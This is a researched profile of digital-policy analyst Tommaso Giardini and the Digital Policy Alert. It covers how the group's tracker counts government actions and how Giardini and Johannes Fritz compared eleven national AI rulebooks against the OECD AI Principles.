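# Tommaso Giardini: career, research and views on AI regulation

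## Giardini's education, his role and the organisation he works for

Tommaso Giardini is an analyst of digital regulation and Associate Director of the Digital Policy Alert, a free public database of laws, proposals, orders and investigations that affect the digital economy. The St. Gallen Endowment for Prosperity through Trade, a Swiss non-profit foundation, runs the database. Giardini's work of most interest to AI governance is with Johannes Fritz, who heads both the database and the foundation. They compare the text of national AI rules clause by clause to identify which duties each government imposes, on whom, and in what terms. A company that wants to sell one AI system in both the European Union and the United States has to deal with this wording, but comparisons of AI policy often cover only each country's general approach, such as strict in the EU and permissive in the US.

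### Education and post

Giardini studied at the University of St. Gallen, where he took a Master's in Law and Economics and helped to found the university's Law Clinic, according to ProMarket's *Tommaso Giardini*, the fullest of his published biographies. Law clinics let students work on real legal questions, usually under supervision. His biographies are short and nearly identical, and they don't include the year he joined the Digital Policy Alert or any earlier job. He was publishing with Fritz by November 2023.

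Giardini's degree suits his work. Law and economics is the study of legal rules through their costs and the incentives they create, and his publications require both a close reading of statutes and an estimate of what the differences between them mean for firms. His author page at IMD, the Lausanne business school, lists his interests as the systematic monitoring and comparative analysis of digital policy across countries. His day-to-day job is the monitoring, which ProMarket describes as daily updates on the regulation of AI, social media and e-commerce in the major economies. ProMarket adds that Politico and Bloomberg have featured his work.

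The Digital Policy Alert still listed him as Associate Director on its website in late May 2026. The May edition of its monthly news review, Buza and Giardini (2026), *Global Digital Policy Roundup*, appeared on 11 June under his name and that of a colleague, Maria Buza. Buza has signed later editions with other people, including those for June (Buza and Vaithyanathan, 2026) and September (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026). The bylines change often, so his absence from a few editions is weak evidence that he has changed jobs, and no announcement of a change has been found.

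In July 2025 Giardini spoke in Geneva at a meeting of the Research Partnership Platform, a forum on competition and consumer policy at the United Nations' trade and development body, UNCTAD. The cover sheet UNCTAD added to his slides, Giardini (2025), *Introducing the Digital Policy Alert*, lists him as "Dr. Tommaso Giardini, University of Zurich", but the biographies mention only the Master's degree, and the slides themselves present the St. Gallen Endowment as "Our Institution". A Zurich research network's profile of him, the University of Zurich's *Tommaso Giardini*, also lists no degree beyond the Master's and gives his employer as the Digital Policy Alert and the Endowment.

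The cover sheet has at least one mistake. Its title, *Revisiting State Restraints*, belongs to a talk given the same day by Eleanor Fox, an emerita professor at New York University School of Law (Fox, 2025). UNCTAD's online list of documents repeats the wrong title, the "Dr." and the Zurich affiliation. Someone probably copied one entry into the other, so the list does little to confirm the doctorate or the affiliation. The affiliation may have come from the network profile. Giardini could still hold a doctorate or be finishing one, since a two-line biography might leave it out. Several sources do agree on his Master's degree and his post at the Digital Policy Alert.

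### The St. Gallen Endowment and the Digital Policy Alert

The Endowment grew out of an older project, the Global Trade Alert. Simon Evenett, a professor of international trade at the University of St. Gallen, launched it in June 2009, when many economists feared that the financial crisis would push governments into protectionism, as the slump of the 1930s had. Evenett's team recorded and published individual government measures that affected foreign commerce. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, it tracked export bans on medical goods.

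The Global Trade Alert was a university project for more than ten years. The University of St.Gallen reported in *New Foundation created to take forward the work of the Global Trade Alert* (2020) that Evenett, the university and the Max Schmidheiny Foundation created the Endowment on 25 November 2020 as the project's permanent home. The staff moved there from the university's economics institute. Thomas Schmidheiny became chairman, the university's rector became vice-chairman, and Fritz became the first chief executive. Under Swiss law, nobody may withdraw profits from the foundation, and all its income and capital must go to its stated activities.

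The Digital Policy Alert followed in 2021 and applies the same method to a different subject. Staff collect, classify and review each government action and link it to the official source. By its own count, it covers more than fifty jurisdictions and over a dozen policy areas, of which AI is one. Its recent publications cover the digital clauses of American tariff deals, data protection in Africa and Switzerland's planned rules for online platforms. The organisation also offers CLaiRK, a set of free online tools for reading and comparing legal texts and asking questions about them.

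A trade monitor has reason to cover privacy law and AI safety because digital rules can get in the way of trade. Tariffs and export bans deliberately treat foreigners differently from locals, whereas most digital rules apply to everyone who does business in the country. But when each country writes these rules differently, a firm has to meet several sets of requirements to offer one product. Evenett and Fritz had taken this view before Giardini's name appeared on any of the joint reports discussed here. *Emergent Digital Fragmentation: The Perils of Unilateralism* (Evenett and Fritz, 2022) drew on both databases. Fragmentation here means the splitting of a global market into national or regional ones. Three years later, Giardini opened his Geneva talk with a slide headed "Emergent fragmentation in digital policy".

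The Digital Policy Alert describes its parent, the Endowment, as neutral. This is fair in that the Endowment is independent of the governments it monitors and anyone can check a database entry against the official text, but the Endowment does have a position on trade. The World Economic Forum's profile, *St. Gallen Endowment for Prosperity through Trade*, lists among its aims prosperity and peace through "undistorted, cross-border economic activity". The Max Schmidheiny Foundation, one of its founding backers, says more bluntly in *St. Gallen Endowment for Prosperity through Trade (SGEPT)* that the Endowment "counters economic nationalism" by making economic policy transparent. Evenett explained the theory behind this at the founding, saying that "protectionism thrives in a factual vacuum".

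The Digital Policy Alert has a similar commitment in its mission statement, which calls for a regulatory ecosystem that is "interoperable, transparent, and readily accessible". Rules are interoperable when they work together across borders without being identical, for example because one country accepts another's safety tests. Giardini's recommendation of interoperability therefore matches a goal his employer already supported. This is no reason to distrust the comparison of legal texts, which a reader can repeat, but it matters more for the judgement that differences between the rules are a problem. A trade economist and a consumer advocate, for example, may start from different assumptions about that.

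### Work with Johannes Fritz

Fritz is an economist. The Hinrich Foundation's *Johannes Fritz* lists a doctorate from the University of St. Gallen and further training in computational text analysis and machine learning at the University of California, Berkeley. That training is unusual in trade policy and useful for a project that must turn thousands of pages of law into comparable data. According to the OECD's *Johannes Fritz*, a speaker's biography, Fritz is also a senior fellow at IMD and teaches economic history, economic thought and digital trade at the universities of Bern, Fribourg and Oxford.

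Before their joint work on AI, Fritz and Giardini compared the data rules of the G20, the group of major economies, along 45 dimensions in *Data Governance Regulation in the G20* (2023). They found large differences in the rules on sending data abroad and in the penalties for breaches, and smaller ones in the rules on how firms may process data. They argued that some policies split markets by design, most clearly data localisation, which requires firms to keep data on servers inside the country. Other policies do so by accident, when the cost of compliance, legal uncertainty and the risk of liability lead a firm to leave a market that no government meant to close. They recommended clearer domestic rules, shared principles and mutual recognition, under which one country accepts compliance with another's rules as sufficient. In much of their later AI work, they likewise sort rules into categories,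 compare them country by country and argue for ways to make different countries' rules work together.

Fritz and Giardini began their AI series on 30 April 2024 with *Handbook for the Mapping of AI Rules* (Fritz and Giardini, 2024), a taxonomy meant to give regulators a common vocabulary for the duties in AI rules and the companies subject to them. The same day, they released a first finding from it, on the priorities of different governments (Fritz and Giardini, 2024). A second finding, *Governments use different policy areas for each OECD AI Principle* (Fritz and Giardini, 2024), followed on 3 May. The full study, *The Anatomy of AI Rules* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024), appeared on 27 June. It compared eleven AI rulebooks from seven jurisdictions, where a rulebook is any government text that sets out rules or guidance for AI, including bills and voluntary frameworks. The pair also wrote a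 shorter version of the argument for ProMarket.

Fritz is listed first on everything in this sequence except the full study, which lists Giardini first. The usual order may just be alphabetical, so it isn't evidence of who did what. The reversed order suggests that Giardini led the full study, the largest piece of the project, though neither has published an account of how they divided the work.

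Giardini's documented role in work with other colleagues is smaller. He has co-written the monthly *Global Digital Policy Roundup* in the American outlet Tech Policy Press with Buza and Aishwarya Vaithyanathan. His name comes last on the edition covering August 2025 (Buza, Vaithyanathan and Giardini, 2025), and readers' questions about the series go to Buza. The Digital Policy Alert's public list of reports doesn't show authors, so he may have led other reports. *The Anatomy of AI Rules* is the clearest case of a major report with Giardini as first author.

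He has also written for executives. In *AI compliance is a strategy problem*, an article for IMD, Giardini told companies to weigh the risk of breaking AI rules when planning to expand abroad. He also warned that a team that knows data protection will now have to learn several other fields of law.

### The OECD AI Principles

Giardini and Fritz needed a standard that belonged to no single country to compare laws with different vocabularies, so they used the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted the principles in 2019 and revised them in May 2024, after the first papers of the series had come out. Fritz and Giardini updated those papers on 25 June, two days before they published the full study. The principles also have some standing outside the OECD, because the G20, which includes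 China, endorsed principles drawn from them in 2019.

There are five principles for those who develop, deploy or operate AI:

- Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: AI should benefit people and the planet, for instance by reducing inequality and protecting the environment.
- Human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy: AI should respect the law and people's rights, which covers discrimination, data protection and human oversight.
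- Transparency and explainability: people should know when they are dealing with AI, and those whom it harms should be able to understand and challenge its output.
- Robustness, security and safety: a system should work properly under normal use and foreseeable misuse, and people should be able to override or shut it down if it threatens to cause harm.
- Accountability: those who build or run a system should answer for how it works, keep records that allow others to trace its decisions, and manage its risks throughout its life.

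An OECD recommendation of this kind carries political weight but has no legal force. A government that endorses it does not have to pass any law. It can meet its commitment with a statute and fines, a voluntary code, or guidance to existing regulators.

The breadth of the wording probably matters as much as the lack of enforcement. To apply a principle of transparency, one government might require a chatbot to identify itself as a machine, another might require an invisible watermark in every generated image, and a third might make developers file technical documents with a regulator. All three could truthfully claim to apply the principle, yet a company that had met the first requirement would have made almost no progress on the other two. Making the principle binding would not by itself solve this. EU directives bind member states to a result but let them choose the means, and the national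 laws that follow often differ in ways that firms notice.

The OECD also does not rank the five principles, although they can conflict. Publishing how a model works serves transparency but may help an attacker, and keeping detailed logs serves accountability but may reduce privacy. Each government has to decide how to balance them. Giardini and Fritz therefore could not use the principles alone to tell whether two laws matched. They divided the five into 74 regulatory requirements, each a single type of duty, right or prohibition, and looked for those in the legal texts.

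## The running record of government action, and how he presents it

Governments amend, delay and repeal AI rules, so a comparison of legal texts soon goes out of date. The Digital Policy Alert's Activity Tracker records each government action as it happens. Giardini co-wrote the tracker's handbook and uses the tracker for talks, articles and tallies of AI regulation. The tracker is useful for finding out what has happened to a particular measure, but the tallies need more careful reading because they depend on how the team divides laws into entries.

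### How a government act becomes an entry

The tracker has two units, interventions and events, as Fritz and Giardini (2025) explain in *The DPA Activity Tracker Handbook*. An intervention is a change in policy, for example a new duty to label AI-generated images. An event is one step in the life of that change, such as the introduction of a bill, a vote, or the day a law takes effect. The website now calls interventions "policy or regulatory changes".

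Staff look for acts by legislatures, courts and executive bodies, including regulators. For each one, they write a short dated description and link it to the official source. The Digital Policy Alert's *Partial amendment to Act on Promotion of Industrial Digital Transformation*, an entry on a South Korean law about AI in industry, links to the country's legal information portal under the label "Official". Staff also check entries in a two-step review.

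They then add two groups of tags. One identifies the authority by country, level and branch of government, and type of body. The other describes the measure's substance by broad policy area (such as data governance), more specific policy instrument, and economic activity regulated. The team adds new instruments to the list over time, such as one for government access to data in February 2025.

The Digital Policy Alert's *Activity Tracker* has a separate entry for each instrument a text uses. For example, a Chinese notice of February 2026 on tax relief for returned e-commerce goods appears twice, once for import tariffs and once for export tariffs. This helps readers who care about only one instrument, but it also makes the number of entries larger than the number of laws.

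### The EU's AI Act in the tracker

The Digital Policy Alert's record of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, shows how the system works over a long period. One entry, *AI Act including Artificial Intelligence authority governance provisions*, covers only the parts of the Act that set up its supervisory bodies, including the AI Office within the European Commission. The Digital Policy Alert lists this entry under the policy area "design and testing standards" and the economic activity "ML and AI development".

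Its timeline has ten events, starting with the Commission's publication of its proposal on 21 April 2021. The status stayed "under deliberation" for three years while the Council, which represents the member governments, and the European Parliament settled their positions and negotiated. The Parliament's final vote on 13 March 2024 didn't change the status, because the Council still had to agree. The status became "adopted" when the Council did so on 21 May 2024, and "in grace period" on 1 August, when the Act was law but most of its duties did not yet apply. The provisions on the supervisory bodies have been "in force" since 2 August 2025. The latest event, a year later, concerns a supervisory power of the AI Office.

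At least one error got through the review process. An event is correctly dated 14 June 2023, when the Parliament adopted its negotiating position, but the description beside it gives the date as 14 May. The error is harmless and easy to catch by checking the official documents.

Enforcement has only begun. Buza and Vaithyanathan reported in the August 2026 roundup that the AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots, had taken effect. Two months later, the Commission was still consulting on the procedural rules for using them, according to Buza and Sherif Taha. An investigation under the Act would probably get its own entry in the tracker, which treats investigations as a separate type of intervention, alongside laws and orders.

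In an email to subscribers, the Digital Policy Alert listed separate entries for other parts of the Act, covering data protection, conformity assessment (checks that a product meets the legal requirements) and cybersecurity. All three concerned "high-risk" AI systems, which face the Act's strictest duties short of a ban, and had a start date of 2 August 2026. Such dates can change if the law is amended. The EU later postponed the high-risk duties through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, and the Digital Policy Alert recorded the Council's adoption of that law on 29 June 2026 as a new event.

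### The talk in Geneva

Giardini presented the database to UNCTAD's Research Partnership Platform on 7 July 2025. In his slides, he gave three reasons to worry about fragmentation: the rapid growth of regulation, its effects across borders, and too little coordination between governments. He said the database went back to 2020 and had recently passed 10,000 interventions. It covered the G20, the EU's member states, Switzerland, six countries in the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN and eight in Africa.

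His charts covered competition and consumer protection, not AI, to suit the forum. He ranked the most active jurisdictions in consumer protection as the United States, South Korea, the EU, Australia and China. In competition, the ranking was the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States, South Korea, China and Japan. Other charts compared the business models that consumer rules target (social media, e-commerce and digital payments) and the instruments governments use, including age verification, user rights and fair-marketing rules. For competition, he also compared four areas of regulation, from merger control to the conduct of a single dominant firm, and counted investigations, laws, orders and policy outlines separately.

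Giardini concluded that trends in both fields "span across continents" and that governments can pursue interoperability because they regulate the same things. The charts support this only in part. The most active jurisdictions are on several continents, but the charts of instruments combine all the countries, so they don't show whether an instrument such as age verification was common everywhere or concentrated in two or three places.

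Later entries in the record support the claim for child safety. Buza and Taha reported that in October 2026 alone, Turkey required social networks to verify users' ages and bar children under 15, Mexico issued a decree on safe digital environments for minors, and Australia's government introduced a bill on a digital duty of care. But a common trend can produce incompatible rules. That same month the Greek Parliament restricted social networks for everyone under 15, while a Hungarian bill would restrict access to high-risk platforms for children under 13 and allow limited accounts up to 16. A platform would need different settings in two EU countries with the same aim. Giardini argued on his last slide that alignment needs transparency "beyond tracking", which the team tries to provide by comparing the legal texts.

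### Country digests and monthly roundups

Most people who use the record probably do so through the team's summaries. The *DPA Digital Digest* series has one for each G20 country, and Giardini co-wrote the editions on Italy for 2023 and 2024. Both describe recent laws and enforcement cases by policy area, including company names and the size of the fines.

AI became a subject of its own between two editions of the *DPA Digital Digest* on Italy. In the 2023 edition, Giardini and Pagnacco (2023) covered Italy's AI strategy briefly under "further points of emphasis", next to digital taxes and crypto assets. They put the best-known AI cases under data governance because Italy's data protection authority had brought them. The authority had temporarily blocked ChatGPT, blocked the companion chatbot Replika over risks to children, and fined the facial recognition company Clearview AI €20 million.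 In the next edition, a year later, Giardini, Deeg and Pagnacco (2024) gave AI a full section. Much of it consisted of those three cases, moved from data governance, but it also had new material, including a bill to require labels and watermarks on AI-generated content and a notice from the authority to OpenAI that some of its data processing might be unlawful.

The monthly roundups in Tech Policy Press are shorter and more frequent. They cover content moderation, AI, competition and data governance, and each item links to an entry in the tracker. Giardini was first author of the edition for July 2025, and he and Buza later wrote those for October 2025, November 2025 and April 2026, among others. The series informs American decision-makers about regulation in the G20 outside the United States.

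The August 2025 edition is typical in how much it covers. Buza, Vaithyanathan and Giardini reported that the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had taken effect, which require developers to keep technical documentation and publish summaries of their training data. The same section covered six Chinese guidelines on identifying AI-generated content, a personal data bill in Argentina, and a report by India's central bank with seven principles and 26 recommendations for AI in finance. The AI Act's duties bind companies and carry fines, while the Indian report only makes recommendations.

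By September 2026 the focus had moved closer to controlling the most capable systems. Buza and Yönt Gökcen's AI highlights included *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which 20 governments and the EU adopted, and an Australian bill on an AI "kill switch" and the control of data centres. They also listed the third version of China's AI safety governance framework, an Italian decree on liability under the AI Act, and a statement by G20 innovation ministers.

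Some of that month's most specific AI rules were outside the AI section. Under content moderation, the authors described the Commission's proposed KIDS Act, which would stop AI companions from keeping a child's past conversations by default and require providers to avoid designs that foster emotional dependency. Under competition, they reported a British plan for a choice screen on Google search that would include AI assistants.

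### What the counts measure

Giardini's best-known figures on AI come from his August 2024 article for IMD, where he reported that governments had advanced over 440 regulatory developments affecting AI in the previous year (Giardini, 2024). The United States had 171, the EU and its member states 99, and the United Kingdom 56, leaving roughly 115 for all other countries. The most common policy areas were design and testing standards, data governance and consumer protection.

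These figures are more than two years old, and the newest available total is for digital policy as a whole. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *Digital Policy Alert (DPA) Activity Tracker*, a directory listing last modified on 30 April 2026, gives 23,243 events and 12,806 policy changes. An earlier page, the Digital Society Initiative's *The Digital Policy Alert*, listed just over 3,800 changes. The database grew partly because the team added countries and instruments, so its growth overstates the growth of regulation.

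The 2024 ranking counts measures regardless of how strict they are, so one that restricts companies has the same weight as one that frees them. The United States came first with no general federal law on AI, in the year that the EU adopted the most comprehensive AI law in the world. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes two American state laws with opposite effects, each of which would add one to an American total. Utah made providers of mental health chatbots disclose that users are talking to AI and banned advertising in the chat, whereas Montana's Right to Compute Act protects the use of computing from state restrictions. The EU's Digital Omnibus adds to the European total even though it delays duties counted in earlier entries.

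The tracker also counts voluntary texts. For example, it gives the status "adopted" to the New Delhi AI Impact Summit Declaration, a voluntary framework that 87 countries endorsed in February 2026. Users of the Digital Policy Alert's charts can separate binding from non-binding policies, but this doesn't show how demanding a binding rule is, whether anyone enforces it, or whether companies changed their behaviour.

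The totals also depend heavily on what counts as a "development". If the 2024 tally counts events, the entry on the AI Act's supervisory bodies would account for four in the twelve months before the article: the provisional agreement, the Parliament's vote, the Council's adoption and the start of the grace period. If the three entries on high-risk systems have the same history, the four entries together would account for sixteen developments, or about a sixth of the European total, for one law. If the tally counts policy changes, they would account for only four. Parliamentary customs matter too, because a country where any legislator can easily file a bill will look more active than one where the government drafts nearly all of them. Members of Brazil's Chamber of Deputies introduced more than 30 bills on child safety online in August 2025, and most bills of this kind never become law.

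Deciding what counts as AI is also hard. The South Korean law on AI in industry is tagged with the economic activity "cross-cutting", not "ML and AI development", so a search for the second tag alone would miss it. The Italian ChatGPT case could count as data protection, AI or both.

The team's totals are hard to use without definitions. In *Governments prioritise different OECD AI Principles*, Fritz and Giardini (2024) reported in April that the Digital Policy Alert had tracked over 600 AI-related developments since 2021. In June, Giardini and Fritz reported over 600 since January 2023. Both could be true, because "over 600" is a minimum and the June figure covers only developments that target AI providers. The August tally fits either version. At 440 a year, governments would have produced about 660 developments in the eighteen months to June 2024, but the April figure also works if they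 did little about AI in 2021 and 2022. One of the dates could also be a mistake.

Researchers can still make a better count, because the data are free to download and reuse. They could choose one unit, keep the list of countries fixed, and include only binding rules that are in force. The result would be much smaller than the headline totals, and a fairer guide to how many AI rules companies have to follow.

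## The comparison of eleven AI rulebooks

For *The Anatomy of AI Rules*, Giardini and Fritz read eleven AI rulebooks and recorded the duties, rights and prohibitions in each, which even a careful count of rules would not show. They found that governments differ at three levels: they emphasise different OECD AI Principles, choose different requirements to apply the same principle, and word the same requirement differently. The evidence is strongest for the differences in wording. It is weakest for the differences in emphasis, because the percentages used to measure them depend on how Giardini and Fritz sorted the requirements.

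### The texts and the method

The authors chose what they considered the world's most advanced AI rulebooks. A companion article, *Two AI Transparency Concerns that Governments Should Align On* (Giardini, Fischer and Fritz, 2024), gives the legal status of each text in July 2024.

| Jurisdiction | Rulebooks | Status in July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | A general AI bill | Bill |
| Brazil | Bill 2338/2023, a general AI bill | Bill |
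| Canada | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | Bill |
| China | Regulations on recommendation algorithms, on deep synthesis (AI that generates or alters media) and on generative AI | In force |
| EU | AI Act | Law, with most duties not yet applicable |
| South Korea | A general AI bill | Bill |
| United States | Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, Executive Order on AI, and the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Adopted, but without direct obligations for firms |

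Only four of the eleven, the AI Act and the three Chinese regulations, were binding law for companies.

In the handbook to their taxonomy, Fritz and Giardini justify its common vocabulary with the duck test, meaning that two provisions that do the same thing get the same tag, whatever their drafters called them. The team used the taxonomy to tag the rulebooks paragraph by paragraph and matched each type of requirement to an OECD principle. This let the authors calculate the share of a jurisdiction's requirements under each principle, identify requirements shared by several countries, and compare the wording of provisions with the same tag.

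The list of requirements seems to have changed over time. The handbook mentions 80 regulatory tools, the ProMarket article 70 requirements, and the full study 74.

The team found 744 uses of these 74 requirements. Fritz and Giardini report that only three requirements appear in all seven jurisdictions and that over a third appear in just one or two. Counting each requirement once per rulebook would therefore give at most 643 uses (three requirements in all eleven texts, 46 in at most ten, and 25 in at most the six Chinese and American ones). They must have counted some requirements several times in the same text, presumably once for each provision that contains them. A law that sets out a duty separately for developers, importers and users would then score higher than a law that states it once for everyone.

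The same tags are the basis of CLaiRK, which the Digital Policy Alert began building in the first half of 2024. Users can pick a requirement and see the relevant passages highlighted in a rulebook, or compare the corresponding passages of several rulebooks with the differences marked in colour. Readers can also use it to check the study, for example by looking up a clause if they doubt that it concerns fairness.

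CLaiRK also has a chatbot that uses retrieval-augmented generation. The software finds relevant passages in the legal texts, and a language model uses them to write an answer with citations. These answers need more caution than the tagged texts. On the chatbot's page, *Clairk Chat BETA*, Digital Policy Alert warns that it can make mistakes and tells users to check its answers against the linked originals.

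### Three layers of divergence

Fritz and Giardini find that accountability makes up a large share of the requirements in every jurisdiction, with over 40 percent in the EU's AI Act and over 30 percent in the American texts. Fairness, their short name for the principle on human rights and democratic values, has its highest share in China, at over 30 percent. Safety accounts for about 20 percent across the jurisdictions. Transparency accounts for around 25 percent in Argentina, Brazil, Canada and South Korea, 15 percent in China and the EU, and under 10 percent in the United States. Inclusive growth has the smallest share overall, and its highest is only slightly over 10 percent, in the United States.

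Governments also use different requirements to apply the same principle, and they draw these from ten policy areas. More than half of the 744 uses concern either regulatory compliance and transparency or design and testing standards. Consumer protection, data governance and content moderation are less common. Governments use competition, intellectual property and labour law for only one principle each. For fairness alone, they draw on six areas, and even within one area they choose different requirements. To deal with discrimination, for example, some give people a right to contest an AI system's output, while others prohibit discriminatory systems. The only requirements that all seven jurisdictions share are data protection, non-discrimination and the disclosure of technical documentation.

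These figures depend partly on the number of categories used. Almost every government would have seemed to agree with the others if there had been five broad categories, and almost none would have if there had been several hundred narrow ones. Because there is no correct number, the finding that over a third of requirements appear in only one or two jurisdictions can't show how far apart governments are in absolute terms. It does show that agreement on the OECD principles extends only to a limited degree to the details of the legal texts.

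In their ProMarket article, Fritz and Giardini illustrate all three layers with China and the EU. Fairness makes up over 30 percent of China's requirements but only 15 percent of the EU's. To achieve it, both impose non-discrimination and data protection requirements, but China adds content moderation and the EU adds human oversight. Their non-discrimination rules also differ. China requires providers of generative AI to prevent ethnically discriminatory content, and providers of recommendation algorithms to prevent price discrimination. The EU bans some practices outright, such as social scoring, and requires high-risk systems to be safeguarded against biased training data and continuously monitored for discrimination. Filtering ethnic slurs from a chatbot's answers to comply in China therefore does not help a company check a recruitment tool's training data for the EU.

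But part of this gap comes from comparing only AI rulebooks. The EU does regulate content moderation, mainly through the Digital Services Act, which was not among the eleven texts. The Chinese regulations cover three specific technologies, whereas the AI Act covers most uses of AI. A requirement that seems to be missing from a country's AI rules may be in another of its laws, which companies would still have to follow.

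### The papers on transparency and safety

Giardini examined two of the principles in more detail with colleagues at the Digital Policy Alert. *AI Transparency and Explainability* (2024), written with the analyst Nora Fischer, starts from governments' shared concerns that people may not realise they are dealing with AI and can't see how it reaches its results. It compares watermarking, disclosure that an AI system is in use, technical disclosure, and rights to request information.

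Watermarking best shows why Giardini and colleagues compared the wording of the rules. According to their article, China requires providers to mark AI-generated content without obstructing the user's view of it, and is stricter about the mark's position and visibility where the content could mislead the public. The EU requires providers to mark output in a machine-readable format so that it can be detected as artificial. It separately requires those who use AI to make deepfakes, or texts that inform the public on matters of public interest, to disclose this. The American executive order only told officials to prepare a report and guidance. The article defines watermarking as a visible label or disclaimer, but a machine-readable mark can be invisible. A simple count would show China and the EU in agreement, even though a developer may need a different technique for each.

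The rules on telling people that AI is in use differ mostly in which systems they cover. South Korea's bill covered only high-risk systems, and Brazil's covered any system that interacts with people. The EU's rules cover both groups, and China's cover recommendation algorithms.

Rules on technical disclosure trade off breadth against detail. Brazil's bill covered all AI systems but asked for little detail and set no format, while the EU covers only high-risk systems and general-purpose models but lists exactly what developers must disclose. On rights to information, Brazil's bill was the most specific about what a person could learn, including the data and criteria behind a decision and the roles of AI and humans in making it. South Korea's gave the most detail on how to make a request. Only the EU made exceptions to the right to know that AI is in use, such as in criminal investigations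 or where its use is obvious.

A week after the transparency paper, Giardini published a similar one with Philine Jenzer and Anna Pagnacco, *AI Robustness, Security and Safety* (2024). They compare five requirements in detail: system safety, data security, testing, prohibition, and a group made up of registration, authorisation and licensing. They mention severe risks as part of the international background, through the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which China, the EU, the United States and other governments issued together, and a declaration that some countries signed at the Seoul summit that followed.

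None of the five requirements is specific to severe risks, such as AI that helps someone build a biological weapon or that escapes its developer's control. Rules on these risks could come under testing or prohibition, alongside ordinary product safety rules. The list also omits risk assessment and risk management, which are central to most regulation of the most capable models, because the authors had by then moved them to accountability. To find out how the eleven rulebooks deal with catastrophic risk, a reader would have to search under both principles and pick out the relevant clauses. For example, the American executive order required developers of very large models to report on them to the government, and the AI Act has additional duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk".

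### How much depends on the coding

The percentages changed when the OECD revised its principles in May 2024, although no national rule had changed. The OECD moved its provisions on traceability and risk management from the safety principle to the accountability principle. To match, Giardini and Fritz moved risk assessment, disclosure, management, monitoring and notification to accountability, and placed data security and incident notification under safety. *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024) reports that accountability's overall share rose by 8 points to 32 percent, while safety's fell by 7 points. In Canada and the United States, accountability's share rose by 16 points.

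About half of the American share of over 30 percent therefore comes from the reassignment. A duty to assess a system's risks serves both safety and accountability, and whichever principle it is assigned to will look like a higher priority. The paper deserves credit for reporting the size of the effect. The reassignment doesn't affect the list of requirements that all seven jurisdictions share, or the comparisons of wording, since neither relies on the OECD principles.

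The percentages are poor evidence of what a government cares about most because, like the tracker's tallies, they count strict and mild duties equally. A ban on social scoring closes off a whole line of business, but it adds no more to the EU's total than a duty to keep a record. This probably inflates accountability's share, because rules on documentation, reporting and risk management take many clauses to write, while a ban can take one.

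The study also compares bills and voluntary guidance alongside laws. Giardini and Fischer acknowledge this in a footnote and explain that they wanted a common language for international AI rules. This approach is reasonable for a government drafting a law, since a well-written bill can be as instructive as a statute, but it is misleading for a company. Giardini, Fischer and Fritz write that all eleven rulebooks require some form of technical disclosure, but one of the eleven is the NIST framework, which a company is free to ignore.

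A newer taxonomy, *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), deals with this problem by leaving out voluntary guidance. It criticises earlier frameworks for treating binding and non-binding texts alike, because people may then believe that the law protects them when it doesn't. It compares five texts, all of them also in Giardini and Fritz's study: the AI Act, the American executive order, the Canadian and Brazilian bills, and China's regulation on generative AI. Its eleven metrics include adoption status, enforcement, sanctions and stakeholder consultation. Unlike Giardini and Fritz's totals, these metrics would help a reader judge whether a rule is likely to have any effect, though they wouldn't help an engineer work out what kind of watermark to build.

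Even this stricter approach has trouble separating law from other texts. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* says it covers only binding instruments, but two of its five texts were bills that had not passed. It also treats the American executive order as binding because of the reporting duty for large models, whereas Giardini and his co-authors put the order among texts without direct obligations for firms. Giardini and Fritz could have kept their wide selection and published separate figures for laws, bills and guidance.

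*Artificial intelligence policy worldwide* (Hilliard, Gulley and colleagues, 2026) gives some independent support to the broad findings. It surveys AI laws and enforcement in eight jurisdictions, including the United Kingdom, Russia and Singapore, which Giardini and Fritz left out. Hilliard and colleagues found that the main requirements concern transparency and notification, accountability, and fairness. They also found that many general AI laws put the strictest duties on high-risk systems but define those systems differently. This is the same pattern of shared ideas and different details, though they give transparency more prominence than Giardini and Fritz's percentages suggest.

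### What has become of the eleven rulebooks

The study describes the rules of mid-2024, and most of its texts have since changed, stalled or lost their force. The American ones have fared worst. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. The Blueprint never had legal force, and the administration that issued it has left office. The NIST framework survived the change of president, but in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 the White House called for NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. The study included no state laws, and AI regulation in the United States now happens mainly at state level, according to *AI Watch*, a tracker run by the law firm White & Case.

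The Canadian bill lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, but an outdated line in *AI Watch* still describes the bill as expected to regulate AI. Argentina's bill has probably lapsed too, since Argentine bills expire if neither chamber passes them by the end of the following parliamentary year.

Brazil's bill has advanced but isn't law. The Senate approved it unanimously on 10 December 2024, after Giardini and Fritz had finished their coding. The Chamber of Deputies planned to vote on it on 27 May 2026 but didn't, the law firm TozziniFreire reported in *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026). On 1 October the bill was still before the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached, according to the Senate's news service in *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

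South Korea passed the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. Buza and Vaithyanathan reported five bills in July 2026 to amend the Act and related legislation, on subjects including non-discrimination and disclosure for generative AI. Giardini and Fritz had already found non-discrimination requirements in the earlier bill.

China has kept its three regulations and added to them. In July 2026, its internet regulator published the eighteenth batch of registered deep synthesis algorithms. New rules for AI services that imitate human personalities took effect the same month. They bar providers from manipulating users through emotional dependence and from offering virtual partners to minors.

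The EU's AI Act is still the most detailed of the eleven, but it was amended by the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. Buza and Vaithyanathan list further changes to the requirements for high-risk systems, including those on design, cybersecurity and registration, and to the legal basis for using sensitive personal data to detect bias. From December 2026, the amendment also bans AI systems designed to generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, if they lack adequate safeguards. A new coding of the Act would have to reflect these changes. The Act's transparency duties, whose text Giardini and Fischer had compared, began to apply in August, according to Clifford Chance's *Tech Policy Unit Horizon Scanner* (2026).

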